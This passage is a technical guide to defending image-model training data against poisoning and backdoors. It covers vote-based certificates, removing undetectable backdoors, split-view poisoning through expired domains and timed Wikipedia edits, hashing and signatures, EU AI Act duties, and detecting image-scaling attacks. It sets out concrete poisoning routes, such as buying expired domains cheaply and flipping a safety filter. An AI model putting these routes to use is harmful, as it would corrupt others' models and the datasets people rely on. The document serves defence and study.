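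A hash function assigns each sample to a part, and it must depend only on that sample. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the sum by the number of parts, and used the remainder. Because a sample's assignment doesn't depend on the other samples, adding or removing one changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Altering an image counts as two changes, removing the original and inserting the new version, because the new version may land in a different part.

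This gives a certificate for each prediction, a number of changes that cannot overturn it:

certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the runner-up is the class with the smallest result.

Suppose 20 networks vote on a photograph, 16 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", and ties go to "cat". The certificate is (16 − 4 − 1) / 2 = 5.5, rounded down to 5. If five networks switch from "dog" to "cat", "dog" still wins 11 to 9. If a sixth switches, the vote is tied and "cat" wins. Each altered image can affect at most two votes, so the certificate covers two altered images but not three.

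The defender can compute this number from the trained networks without knowing whether their training data was clean, because the guarantee holds in both directions. If the actual training set differs from the clean one by at most two altered images, networks trained on the clean set would also have output "dog".

Several histories could have led to the 16–4 vote. Perhaps nobody altered anything, and four networks were simply wrong. An attacker may have altered two images and changed the votes of four networks, which was not enough to change the result. Or an attacker may have altered 300 images, and a clean training set would have produced a majority for "cat". The certificate is 5 in all three cases. In the last case it offers no protection, because the attacker altered more images than it covers, and this can't be detected from the vote count.

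How much this matters depends on the size of the certificates. For at least half the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the prediction against more than 500 insertions or removals on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The figure was 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so nine changes cover only four altered images, or 0.008% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Some poisoning attacks on other models have succeeded with 0.01% of the training set, which would be five images in CIFAR-10. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore needs a separate estimate of how many images could have been altered.

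Later work extended the guarantee but made it no better at showing whether the data was altered. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the attack requires poisoning some of the training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample in more than one network, in a fixed pattern, to get larger certificates, which tolerate more tampering. There may be little room for further improvement. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, both voting schemes are already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness for large problems, as long as the networks learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

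### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The voting scheme leaves open whether someone could find the tampering by other means. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a case in which nobody can find it. A buyer obtains a finished model from an outside developer who may have planted a backdoor. In the paper's example, the US tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The developer then secretly sells tax evaders a way to get their returns approved by making a tiny change in how they write their address.

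Goldwasser and others showed in 2022 that a developer can plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), defines undetectable to mean that honest and backdoored classifiers are computationally indistinguishable, so no efficient test can tell them apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), the backdoor's invisibility is as certain as the security of state-of-the-art encryption, though the work focuses on relatively simple models.

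The later paper shows that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor like this anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to washing one's hands, which removes any germs and does no harm if there are none. The method comes from an old computer science idea for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add numbers modulo 100 but give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45, a user can pick a random number, say 20, and have the program compute 37 + 20 and 45 − 20, which should give 57 and 25. The user then has the program add those two results, which should give 82. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Sabotaging the program's answer to 37 + 45 would hardly matter, because the procedure avoids that input.

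The same approach works on a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its inputs. Suppose the correct output is 3 + 2x, and the attacker has planted the value 100 at x = 10. The buyer asks for the outputs at two random points, x = 4 and x = 7, and gets 11 and 17. The line through these two points gives the correct value at x = 10, which is 23. With many input variables, the buyer picks two random points on a line through the input being checked and uses their outputs to calculate the value at that input. The buyer repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. An accurate model is right at most random points, so the attacker cannot spoil many of them. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials by using more points on each line.

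Their strongest result concerns functions of many yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of simple patterns. The result applies when the true labels are close to a function whose weights are each either zero or at least some minimum size, as in shallow decision trees. The procedure uses the suspect model only to find which patterns have non-zero weights, and a developer cannot falsify that list without making the model noticeably less accurate. The procedure then estimates the weights from fresh, correctly drawn samples, so the developer's other choices do not affect the new model.

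Goldwasser and colleagues measure a defence's success by the total variation distance between the distributions of the cleaned model and a reference model that does not depend on the one supplied. They prove that the two distributions are almost identical, whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. By the bound given earlier, a person who has only the cleaned model has practically no way to tell whether the supplied one had a backdoor. The theorem defines a successful defence by this missing record, which in an image pipeline is a side effect of good prevention.

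The guarantee for linear functions is weaker. The cleaned output falls within a set margin of the correct one, but in the basic version the attacker can choose where within that margin it falls. The margin is also wide compared with the model's own errors, because extending the line magnifies those errors roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. An improved version removes any systematic bias, assuming the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

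All these results have two preconditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of random samples. The real-world data must also belong to a suitable family, with labels close to one of the functions above and, in these proofs, inputs spread evenly over all possible values. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this second precondition as the only true security assumption, since the attacker may control the model but not the world it describes. They also show that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if the labels follow no pattern, cleaning a model takes about as many examples as training a new one.

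Nobody has shown that ordinary photographs meet the second condition, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave the search for broader families of real-world data as an open question. The strongest result also requires samples that the attacker has not touched, and someone who doubts an image collection may have no other source of samples. The theorem is relevant because it proves that removal can succeed even where detection is impossible, but these limits mean it is not a tool for cleaning a dataset.

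Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) also compare two answers in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, which studies attacks on the inputs of a finished model that the defender trained. In one part of their defence, a second, more robust classifier labels the same input, and the defender flags the input if the two labels differ. This works for classification because an image has only one correct label, so if two labels differ, at least one is wrong. It does not work for tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, because two systems can disagree and both be right.

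Gluch and colleagues stress that their setting differs from the earlier paper's, in which a hostile party may have built the model, and neither paper is about altered training images. But their reasoning helps explain why the raw-file comparison gives evidence and not proof. A repaired pixel and the original can differ and both be plausible, because the original may be real detail that the median smoothed away. A difference of 180 at one pixel could come from an attacker or from a dark speck in the scene, whereas a mismatch between two labels shows that one of them is wrong. An attack that replaces the whole shrunken image produces such differences at many of the pixels that the scaling step reads, and a detector can look for that pattern. A hidden trigger changes only a small area, so it is harder to detect.

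## When an image collection needs to be checked for tampering

Robust scaling and repair filters protect the training runs that use them. Whether a team also needs to check its images for tampering depends mostly on where they came from and who will use them next.

### Trust on both sides of a shared dataset

People who train on public images rarely know who handled the files before them. A photograph may go from a photographer to a website, then into somebody's archive or list of links, and then through a downloading program. Anyone who controls one of these stages can alter the photograph. Robust scaling keeps a hidden picture out of the model whichever stage the attacker added it at, but it also hides signs of the attack. Those signs are a useful warning, because a source that supplied a hundred attack images may also have supplied other poison that doesn't depend on scaling.

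Publishers have a different problem, because an attack that fails in their own pipeline can still work in someone else's. Take an 8×8 block of light grey pixels with brightness 200, in which an attacker has set the four middle pixels to 20. At a scaling ratio of 8, OpenCV's default bilinear scaling reads only those four pixels and returns 20, which is almost black. Area scaling averages all 64:

(60 · 200 + 4 · 20) / 64 = 188.75

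A publisher who shrinks the file with area scaling trains on a light grey image and gets a normal model, but a user who downloads the same file and shrinks it with OpenCV's default method trains on a near-black one. The integrity hash matches for both because the file hasn't changed.

The publisher can't rule out tampering by testing its own pipeline more thoroughly, because an attack targets a particular output size and scaling algorithm, and each user may choose differently. The publisher could release only copies already shrunk with area scaling, since the averaging dilutes the planted pixels for everyone. That may be acceptable for everyday photographs, but not for images in which small details matter. The publisher also wouldn't learn whether someone had tampered with its archive.

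### Images that change after someone has listed them

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, has about five billion addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures. Maintainers share lists because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The list stays the same after publication, but whoever controls a website can change what an address returns. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and a later user receive different content from the same address.

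An attacker can change the pictures without breaking into a website. Owners lease domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name. The new owner decides which picture every old address on that domain returns. The captions don't change because they are stored in the maintainer's list.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over this way. They looked up each domain from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and counted it as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by the number of images per dollar. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable even when new, because it took nearly a year to collect and some of its domains had expired before its release in August 2022. On release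 day, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

An attack can succeed with far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose entries whose captions already suited the attack and whose domains cost at most $1,000 in total, then trained a model of the same type as CLIP. The attack made the model assign a chosen picture to the wrong category in 60% of cases. In a second experiment, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a chosen picture as unsuitable, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

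This attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so the researchers also checked whether people were still downloading them. They bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, but returned only error messages. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

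*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found no evidence that anyone had carried out an attack by taking over web domains and replacing their images. For CC3M, a set of captioned web images from 2018, the researchers had the original pictures and could look for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. Only one domain with more than ten images met both conditions, and it belonged to a reseller who returned an advertisement for every picture. In LAION-400M, about three quarters of the domains had at least one modified image by August 2022, but none of those they sampled looked malicious. Images on the web change so often that a change alone is weak evidence of an attack.

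An attacker who owns a domain that hosts some of a dataset's images may not need an image-scaling attack. Nobody looks at most of the pictures in a web-scale dataset, so a visibly different picture will often work. Hiding the substitution becomes worthwhile if a person or an automatic filter checks the full-size files. The attacker could then return a file that looks like the original picture and fits its caption, but turns into a different picture when scaled down.

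### What maintainers have done since

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested that they publish an integrity hash for each image, using the standard function SHA-256. A downloading program can then keep an image only if

H(x′) = h

where x′ is the downloaded file, H is the hash function, and h is the published hash. Six datasets added such hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

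Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Requiring images to match their original hashes also discards many harmless ones. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the original dataset, matched their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed since 2018, most of them probably for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing or re-encoding its images.

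LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 in response to this research. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) withdrew the dataset, compared the stored hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It released the cleaned list in August 2024, which people with older copies could compare with their own to find and delete whatever had been removed.

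Matching files against a list of known attack images can't find one that nobody has reported yet. But if someone later reports it, a team that has kept a hash of every file can quickly check whether it has the same file.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, so checking hashes won't reveal tampering that happened before then.

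| When the attacker alters the image | Does the hash check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer lists it | No, because the hash describes the altered file |
| After listing, but before anyone computes the hash | No, for the same reason |
| After hashing, but before the user downloads it | Yes |
| On the user's own storage | Only if the user checks again |

Wikipedia is one place where data can be altered before it is hashed. Many text datasets come from its official snapshots, and some image datasets list pictures from its articles. The snapshot process works through the articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given page. An attacker can make a malicious edit just before then. Volunteers may soon undo it on the live page, but it stays in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that such edits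 could reach 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia took no other measures, such as blocking the attacker. Checking the snapshot's hash would not reveal the edit, because a matching hash only shows that the user's copy is the same as the one Wikipedia saved.

The period between listing and hashing can be long. LAION-5B contains links from web data collected up to September 2022, and the hashes date from March 2023. Unless LAION hashed copies it had stored at the time of collection, any image that changed in those months has the hash of the changed version.

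The choice of hash function matters too. LAION's account of the cleaned dataset mostly refers to MD5, an older function for which an attacker can construct two different files with the same hash. The attacker could submit the harmless file and later replace it with the other. Nobody has publicly shown a way to do this with SHA-256, so a user who has both hashes should check the SHA-256 one.

If a hash doesn't match, the file has changed, but the change may be harmless. A perceptual hash summarises how an image looks, so it stays roughly the same when someone re-encodes the file. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on them for security, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches. Image-scaling attacks are especially hard to detect this way, because the attack image already looks like the source, and a hash designed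 to tolerate small differences may well miss the attack.

Hashes are also a poor way to find related images. *LENS-GRF* (2026), a study of automatic acne grading, used SHA-256 to look for photographs that appeared in more than one part of a dataset. It notes that different hashes don't rule out a recropped copy or another picture of the same person. Likewise, if an attacker changes one pixel of a known attack image, its hash will no longer match the one on a blocklist.

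A digital signature shows who vouches for a file or a list. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An outsider who replaces both the images and their hashes can't produce a valid signature for the new list. But if a dishonest employee alters the images before the publisher signs the list, the list can contain the altered images' hashes and still have a valid signature.

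A provenance record is a file's history, including who took the picture, who edited it and when. Investigators can use it to find out whom to ask, and signatures on the entries make them harder to forge. But the record contains only what people or programs entered. If an insider alters an image before the first entry, or doesn't record the alteration, every later signature can still be valid.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own defence, which assumes that the maintainer is honest and that nobody has poisoned the list itself. They suggest public logs, similar to those for website security certificates, so that users can confirm they all received the same list. The logs would expose a maintainer who gave one user a different version, but not an attack image that was on everyone's list from the start.

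### Reasons to run a detector

Hashes therefore can't replace an examination of the images themselves. In their 2023 study, Quiring and colleagues gave reasons for detection besides trust in a dataset. A detector can reveal an attack that is still under way and help identify the attacker. If the team has recorded where each file came from, it can trace a flagged image to a supplier or an employee's account. Shrinking the image with the vulnerable algorithm also reveals the hidden picture, which is evidence of the attacker's aim. If that picture shows a stranger in black-framed glasses, the team knows what trigger to look for in other files.

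Tracing often ends in a harmless explanation. The owners of two more domains in CC3M had only let their registration lapse and re-encoded their pictures, but when Carlini and colleagues compared exact hashes, the domains appeared to have changed both their images and their owner.

Another reason is speed. Quiring and colleagues suggest that a one-time check might be preferable in real-time systems. Suppose robust scaling adds r seconds per image, a check takes c seconds, and the system loads each image n times. The check saves time if

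c < n · r.

When a network goes through its training set 90 times, checking each image once saves time over robust scaling if the check takes less than 90 times as long as the extra scaling work. Each frame of live video arrives only once, so the check has to be faster than the extra scaling work. Even for stored images, the saving is usually small, because a team can scale them robustly once and reuse the results. Relying on the check alone also leaves the model open to any attack image that the check misses.

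Detection can also help when nobody can change the scaling step. A company that buys a closed recognition system may have no control over how the system shrinks images, but it can examine files before passing them on. It could also run a repair filter on them, but the filter needs the exact scaling configuration, which the vendor may not disclose, and it modifies every image. A detector leaves the files unchanged, which may matter if a contract or safety approval covers only unmodified inputs.

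### The cost of rejecting images

In 2020, Quiring and colleagues argued against relying on detection. They wanted a defence that would fit into existing systems without disrupting them, and pointed out that with detection alone "the systems would need to cope with rejected inputs". For example, a self-driving car that rejects a suspicious camera frame still needs another way to see the road at that moment.

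This objection is weaker for training data, because a large dataset can usually spare some images. If a check wrongly flags 1% of a million clean images, the team can drop those 10,000 and will probably get much the same model. False alarms matter more if they fall mainly on one kind of picture, such as fences or woven fabric with fine, regular patterns, because the model then sees fewer of these in training. They also matter more in small datasets. If a hospital has only 60 scans of a rare disease, losing even one to a false alarm is a serious loss.

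The reasons from 2020 and 2023 don't contradict each other, because they mostly concern different situations. A running system has to produce an answer for every image, while someone assembling a dataset can set an image aside to check later. A pipeline with robust scaling can also keep running while a person reviews the flagged files.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act covers both prevention and detection. Article 15(5), available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data, and the article explicitly mentions data poisoning.

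This duty does not apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it shortly before then. The National Law Review reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator, lists the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as biometrics, employment and education
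- 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for machinery and medical devices

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 15 is in section 2.

The words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement, and the article does not require a scan of every dataset. But it lists detection separately from prevention, so a developer who relies on robust scaling alone should be ready to explain why detection was not appropriate. A written record of where the images came from and who had access to them would support that explanation.

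Official guidance outside the Act places more emphasis on records. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track where their data came from and to protect it with hashes and digital signatures. It also discusses split-view poisoning. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI the same year. Under these requirements, developers who train on public data should document where and how they obtained it, so that they can tell whether a poisoning attack reported later affects them. Neither document is law, but a customer could require compliance with either in a contract.

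### Deciding whether to check

The table below applies these considerations to common situations. "Scan" means a check for image-scaling attacks only. Detecting visible triggers, wrong labels and replaced pictures requires other methods.

| Situation | Robust scaling or repair filter | Hashes and records | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing full-size images | Protects only the publisher's own training | Publish a signed list of SHA-256 hashes | Yes, before release |
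| Training on images from listed web addresses | Yes | Check any published hashes; keep each file's address and download date | Yes, if someone has to vouch for the data |
| Buying images or accepting them from many people | Yes | Hash each file on arrival and record who supplied it | Yes |
| Using a closed system with unsafe scaling | Only a repair filter in front of the system | Hash each file on arrival | Yes, before the system receives the files |
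| Investigating a suspected attack | Keep it running | Preserve the original files | Yes |
| Training only on images from the team's own cameras | Yes | Hash each file when the camera saves it | Optional while few people have access and the images stay in-house |

In every row, the scan needs the original files, so a team that has kept only shrunken copies should first try to recover the originals.

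### A hospital releasing scans

Suppose a hospital wants to publish 50,000 chest X-rays, each 2016×2016 pixels. Its own model, trained on the X-rays with area scaling, works well. That is little evidence of what other users would get, because they may scale the images differently. If they use OpenCV's bilinear scaling to shrink the images to 224×224, the scaling ratio is 9, an odd whole number, so OpenCV copies only one pixel in 81. An employee or contractor with access to the archive could control what those users train on by changing little more than 1% of the pixels in each image.

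The hospital should scan the files before release, using the scaling configurations researchers are most likely to choose. It can't recall the files afterwards. When LAION withdrew its dataset, it could only urge people to delete their copies.

The hashes in the hospital's archive won't match the published files, because the hospital has to remove patient names before publication, which changes the bytes. The program that removes the names can solve this by checking each file against its old hash just before editing it and computing a new hash immediately afterwards. The hospital can then sign and publish the list of new hashes. If an insider altered a scan before the archive first hashed it, only examining the image itself has a chance of finding the change.

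Article 15(5) applies to AI systems, so it probably places no direct duty on a hospital that only publishes data. But a manufacturer that trains a diagnostic device on the scans may well have to comply. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists AI in medical devices under the August 2028 deadline. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to ask what the hospital checked, and an assurance that the hospital's model works well would not be a sufficient answer.

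### A company training on downloaded photos

Suppose a company downloads photographs from a public list of 10 million web addresses that includes SHA-256 hashes. If the images have disappeared and changed at the same rates as those in CC3M, about 8.8 million are still online, but 5.5 million of these have changed and only 3.3 million match their hashes. In a newer list, a larger share would probably match.

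The company could use only the matching files. This protects it from anyone who took over a domain after the hashing, but excludes two thirds of the dataset. It could also keep the changed files and treat them as coming from an unknown source, but it should scan them first and look for domains that have recently changed owners. The matching files need a scan too if the company has to vouch for the collection.

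Images may still have been tampered with even if a scan for scaling attacks finds nothing. A new domain owner can replace the original picture with a different one that contains no hidden image, which the scan will not detect. Comparing each picture with its caption may catch some of these replacements, but not those that fit the caption.

The company should use robust scaling whether or not it runs the scan, because robust scaling takes little effort and protects against attack images that the scan misses. If the company only wants to train an internal model and makes no promises about the data, it might reasonably skip the scan. If it plans to sell the model or share the photographs, it should scan the original files before replacing them with smaller copies.

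### A closed camera system

Suppose a factory uses fixed cameras to inspect parts on a conveyor belt. The same cameras supplied the training images, which went straight to a server that only a few engineers can access. The factory controls the software and has chosen area scaling. Nobody outside the factory receives the images.

Prevention may be enough here. An outsider has no easy way to insert a file, and if someone did, area scaling would keep a hidden picture from reaching the model. There is also no second user whose pipeline might behave differently. Detection during operation would be a nuisance because, at 20 parts a second and a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 720 parts an hour.

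Even on a closed network, one of the engineers could change labels or add a visible trigger, which area scaling doesn't stop. The factory can reduce this risk at little cost by hashing each image when the camera saves it, storing the hashes where the engineers can't change them, and keeping the originals. If it later sends the images to a contractor who trains with different software, it should scan them first, as the hospital does.

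## How to scan images for scaling attacks

A scan computes one or more scores for every original file and flags the files whose scores are more extreme than those of nearly all clean images. Some methods search for the repeating pattern that an image-scaling attack leaves in a file. Others compare the file's pixels with those of a processed copy. Quiring and colleagues compared 19 methods in a 2023 study and published their code, so a team doesn't have to write a detector from scratch.

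The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep the raw files exactly as they arrived.
2. List the scaling configurations that people may use on the images.
3. Compute the scores of every file for each configuration.
4. Compute the same scores for images known to be clean, and set the thresholds from them.
5. Flag each file that crosses a threshold, and record which score and configuration flagged it.

Even re-saving a file can weaken the evidence. When Quiring and colleagues re-saved images with hidden triggers as strongly compressed JPEGs, the accuracy of their best method for detecting such images fell to about 71%.

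### Which configurations to test

A scan, like the attack itself, works only for a particular scaling configuration. If the scan is configured for a library that reads one of the unaltered pixels in the earlier 4×4 block, it will miss the altered one.

A team that trains with a single pipeline only needs to test that pipeline's configuration. A publisher has to test every configuration that its users are likely to choose, since an attack may target any of them, but can skip robust ones such as area scaling. The rest are mainly nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow, at the input sizes of popular models, such as 224×224 and 299×299. If a pipeline crops images after resizing them, the scan has to test the size before the crop. For example, many pipelines shrink a photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and then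 cut out the central 224×224 pixels, so the scan has to test for 256.

Methods that compare pixels need a separate run for each combination of output size, scaling algorithm and library. Methods that search for a repeating pattern only need to check each output size, because the pattern's position depends on the image size and the output size, not on the algorithm or library. A program can also compute the pattern data once per image and reuse it for every output size.

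Scanning is fairly quick either way. *Decamouflage*, which proposed an earlier set of detectors, timed them on an ordinary desktop computer. The fastest took 3 milliseconds per image and the slowest took 174. At those speeds, scanning a million similar images would take between 50 minutes and two days for each configuration.

### Why the attack produces peaks

Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each a regular alternation of light and dark in some direction. The Fourier spectrum shows how strong each wave is. In the usual display, the centre represents the average brightness, and points further out represent waves that repeat more often across the image. For example, a point 224 steps to the right of the centre represents a wave that repeats 224 times from left to right.

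Ordinary photographs are mostly broad, smooth areas, so their spectrum is bright in the middle and fades towards the edges. An image-scaling attack disturbs this pattern because the scaling step reads pixels at regular intervals, and the attacker has to place the changes at those intervals too.

Suppose a pipeline shrinks an 896×896 image to 224×224, a ratio of 4, and an attacker lowers one pixel in every 4×4 block by 180. Write Δ(x, y) for the change at each pixel. Its spectrum is

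F(u, v) = Σ Δ(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/896),

where the sum runs over all pixels, and u and v say how often the wave repeats in each direction. The planted pixels are 4 apart. If u and v are both multiples of 224, the wave goes through a whole number of cycles between one planted pixel and the next, so all 50,176 changes add up. The strength of that wave is 50,176 · 180, or about 9 million. For every other wave, the changes cancel out exactly.

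In an 896×896 image, u and v each run from −448 to 447. The multiples of 224 in that range are −448, −224, 0 and 224, which gives 4 · 4 = 16 combinations. One of them is the centre, which is bright in any image, so the attack produces 15 telltale peaks.

Quiring and colleagues give the general rule. If c is the position of the centre in each direction and m′ and n′ are the height and width of the shrunken image, the peaks lie at

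(c_m + k₁ · m′, c_n + k₂ · n′),

where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers from −β/2 up to but not including β/2, and β is the scaling ratio in that direction. A whole-number ratio β in both directions therefore gives β² − 1 peaks besides the centre. The chest X-rays in the previous section, which shrink by a factor of 9, would have 80.

Real photographs rarely shrink by a whole-number factor. Going from 1,000 pixels to 224, for example, is a ratio of about 4.46, so the pixels that the scaling step reads are either 4 or 5 apart. The uneven spacing adds smaller peaks, but the main ones stay at multiples of 224. With bilinear or bicubic scaling, the attacker has to change several pixels per block, but the changes still repeat at the same interval, so the peaks don't move.

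The attacker is also hiding a picture, so the changes differ from block to block. Each of the 16 positions is then the center of a small copy of the hidden change's spectrum. If that change has broad light and dark areas, as the difference between two photographs usually does, each copy is brightest at or near its center, so a detector should search a small area around each expected position instead of a single point.

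A publisher also has to test several sizes, because the positions of the peaks depend on the size the attack targets. A scan for 299×299 would search the same image at multiples of 299 and miss the real peaks, the nearest of which would be 75 steps away.

### Two ways to score the peaks

The peak-spectrum score measures how bright the spectrum is at the expected positions. A program takes the logarithm of the spectrum, so that a few very large values don't swamp the rest, and centers a square window on each expected position. Quiring and colleagues used windows of 11×11 values. The program then averages the values in all the windows, and the score is the percentage of the whole spectrum that is darker than this average. A high score is suspicious. Because the score is based on rank instead of brightness itself, it is comparable between dull and high-contrast photographs.

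For peak distance, the program divides the spectrum into one section per expected peak. It finds the brightest point in each section, measures how far that point is from the expected position, and averages the distances. A low average is suspicious. In the 896×896 example, each section is 224 steps wide, with the expected peak in the middle. The spectrum of an unaltered photograph gets dimmer away from its centre, so the brightest point in a section tends to be on the side facing the centre, 112 steps or more from the expected position. An attack that replaces the whole picture brings the average distance close to zero.

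### Comparing the image with a processed copy

Spatial methods work directly on the pixels. One shrinks the image with the suspect configuration, enlarges the result to the original size, and compares it with the original. A clean photograph becomes blurred but stays recognisable, while an attack image turns into the hidden picture.

The other approach compares the file with a copy that a repair filter has processed, as described earlier. Quiring and colleagues call this a clean filter.

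Both approaches need a number for how alike two images are. A common choice is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measured in decibels (dB). It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255) − 10 · log₁₀(MSE)

The first term is about 48.1 for ordinary images, whose brightness runs from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means the images are more alike, and each 10 dB increase means a tenfold drop in the MSE.

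Take the uniform grey image again, with one pixel in sixteen lowered by 180. A perfect repair raises each of these pixels by 180 and leaves the others alone, so

MSE = 180² / 16 = 2,025 and PSNR = 48.1 − 33.1 ≈ 15.1 dB.

Shrinking and then enlarging the image makes the difference even larger. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the dark pixel, and a simple enlargement spreads it over the whole block, so fifteen pixels in sixteen differ from the original by 180. The PSNR drops to about 3.3 dB. The disadvantage is that shrinking also removes fine detail from clean photographs, which lowers their PSNR too.

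A programmer can easily get these numbers wrong. Image files store each brightness in 8 bits, so the largest possible value is 255. If a program squares a difference of 180 without first converting the values to a larger number format, the result wraps around from 32,400 to 144, and the attack image looks almost clean. Quiring and colleagues suspect that an error of this kind led *Decamouflage* to conclude that MSE works and PSNR doesn't. The formula rules out that conclusion, because each number determines the other and both therefore put the images in the same order.

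### Small triggers and why patches help

Now suppose the attacker hides only a small trigger. The black square in the 2023 tests covered 225 pixels of the shrunken image, an area of 15×15. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker has to change just 225 of the 802,816 pixels in the 896×896 file. If each change is again 180, a perfect repair gives

MSE = 225 · 180² / 802,816 ≈ 9.1 and PSNR ≈ 38.5 dB.

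A clean photograph can easily score the same because the filter's estimates are imperfect. The filter repairs one pixel in sixteen, so if each estimate is off by 12 brightness levels, the MSE is 12² / 16 = 9. A whole-image comparison can't distinguish this slight blur from a trigger.

The patch-clean filter shrinks both the original file and its repaired version, then compares the two results patch by patch. Quiring and colleagues used overlapping patches of 44×44 pixels, spaced 11 pixels apart. If the repair is off by 12 levels everywhere, an ordinary patch scores about 26.5 dB, while a patch that contains the whole trigger scores about 12.2 dB. The detection score is the average over all patches minus the lowest one, which here is roughly 14. In a clean image with the same blur, all the patches would score alike, so the detection score would be close to zero.

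This method can't detect an attack that replaces the whole picture, because every patch then scores badly and the lowest score isn't far below the average. A team that wants to find both kinds of attack has to run a second method as well.

The targeted version compares full-size images only at the pixels that the scaling step would read. It takes the 60th percentile of the differences in each patch, then checks whether one patch stands out from the others. A few badly repaired pixels don't raise this value, because about 40% of a patch's relevant pixels have to differ before it rises.

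A small trigger also weakens the peaks in the spectrum. The 225 changes add up to at most 225 · 180 = 40,500, compared with about 9 million for the whole image. But the peaks' expected positions stay the same, and on the logarithmic scale their height drops only from about 7.0 to 4.6. They can still be brighter than the surrounding spectrum, so frequency methods work better for small triggers than whole-image comparisons do.

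### Setting thresholds on clean images

None of these scores has a natural boundary between clean and altered images, so the person running the scan sets a threshold using clean images. For a false positive rate of 1%, they could score 1,000 clean images, sort the scores from most to least suspicious, and place the threshold between the tenth and eleventh. This requires no attack images. *Decamouflage* found that such thresholds worked almost as well as those chosen using both clean and attack images. The paper assumes that a team has about 1,000 images it made itself.

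A team without images known to be clean can reasonably set the threshold from a sample of the suspect collection if attack images are very rare. But if the threshold flags the most suspicious 1% of the sample and attack images make up more than that, the threshold lands among them. With 50 attack images in a sample of 1,000, the tenth most suspicious image is probably an attack image itself, and at least 40 attack images count as clean.

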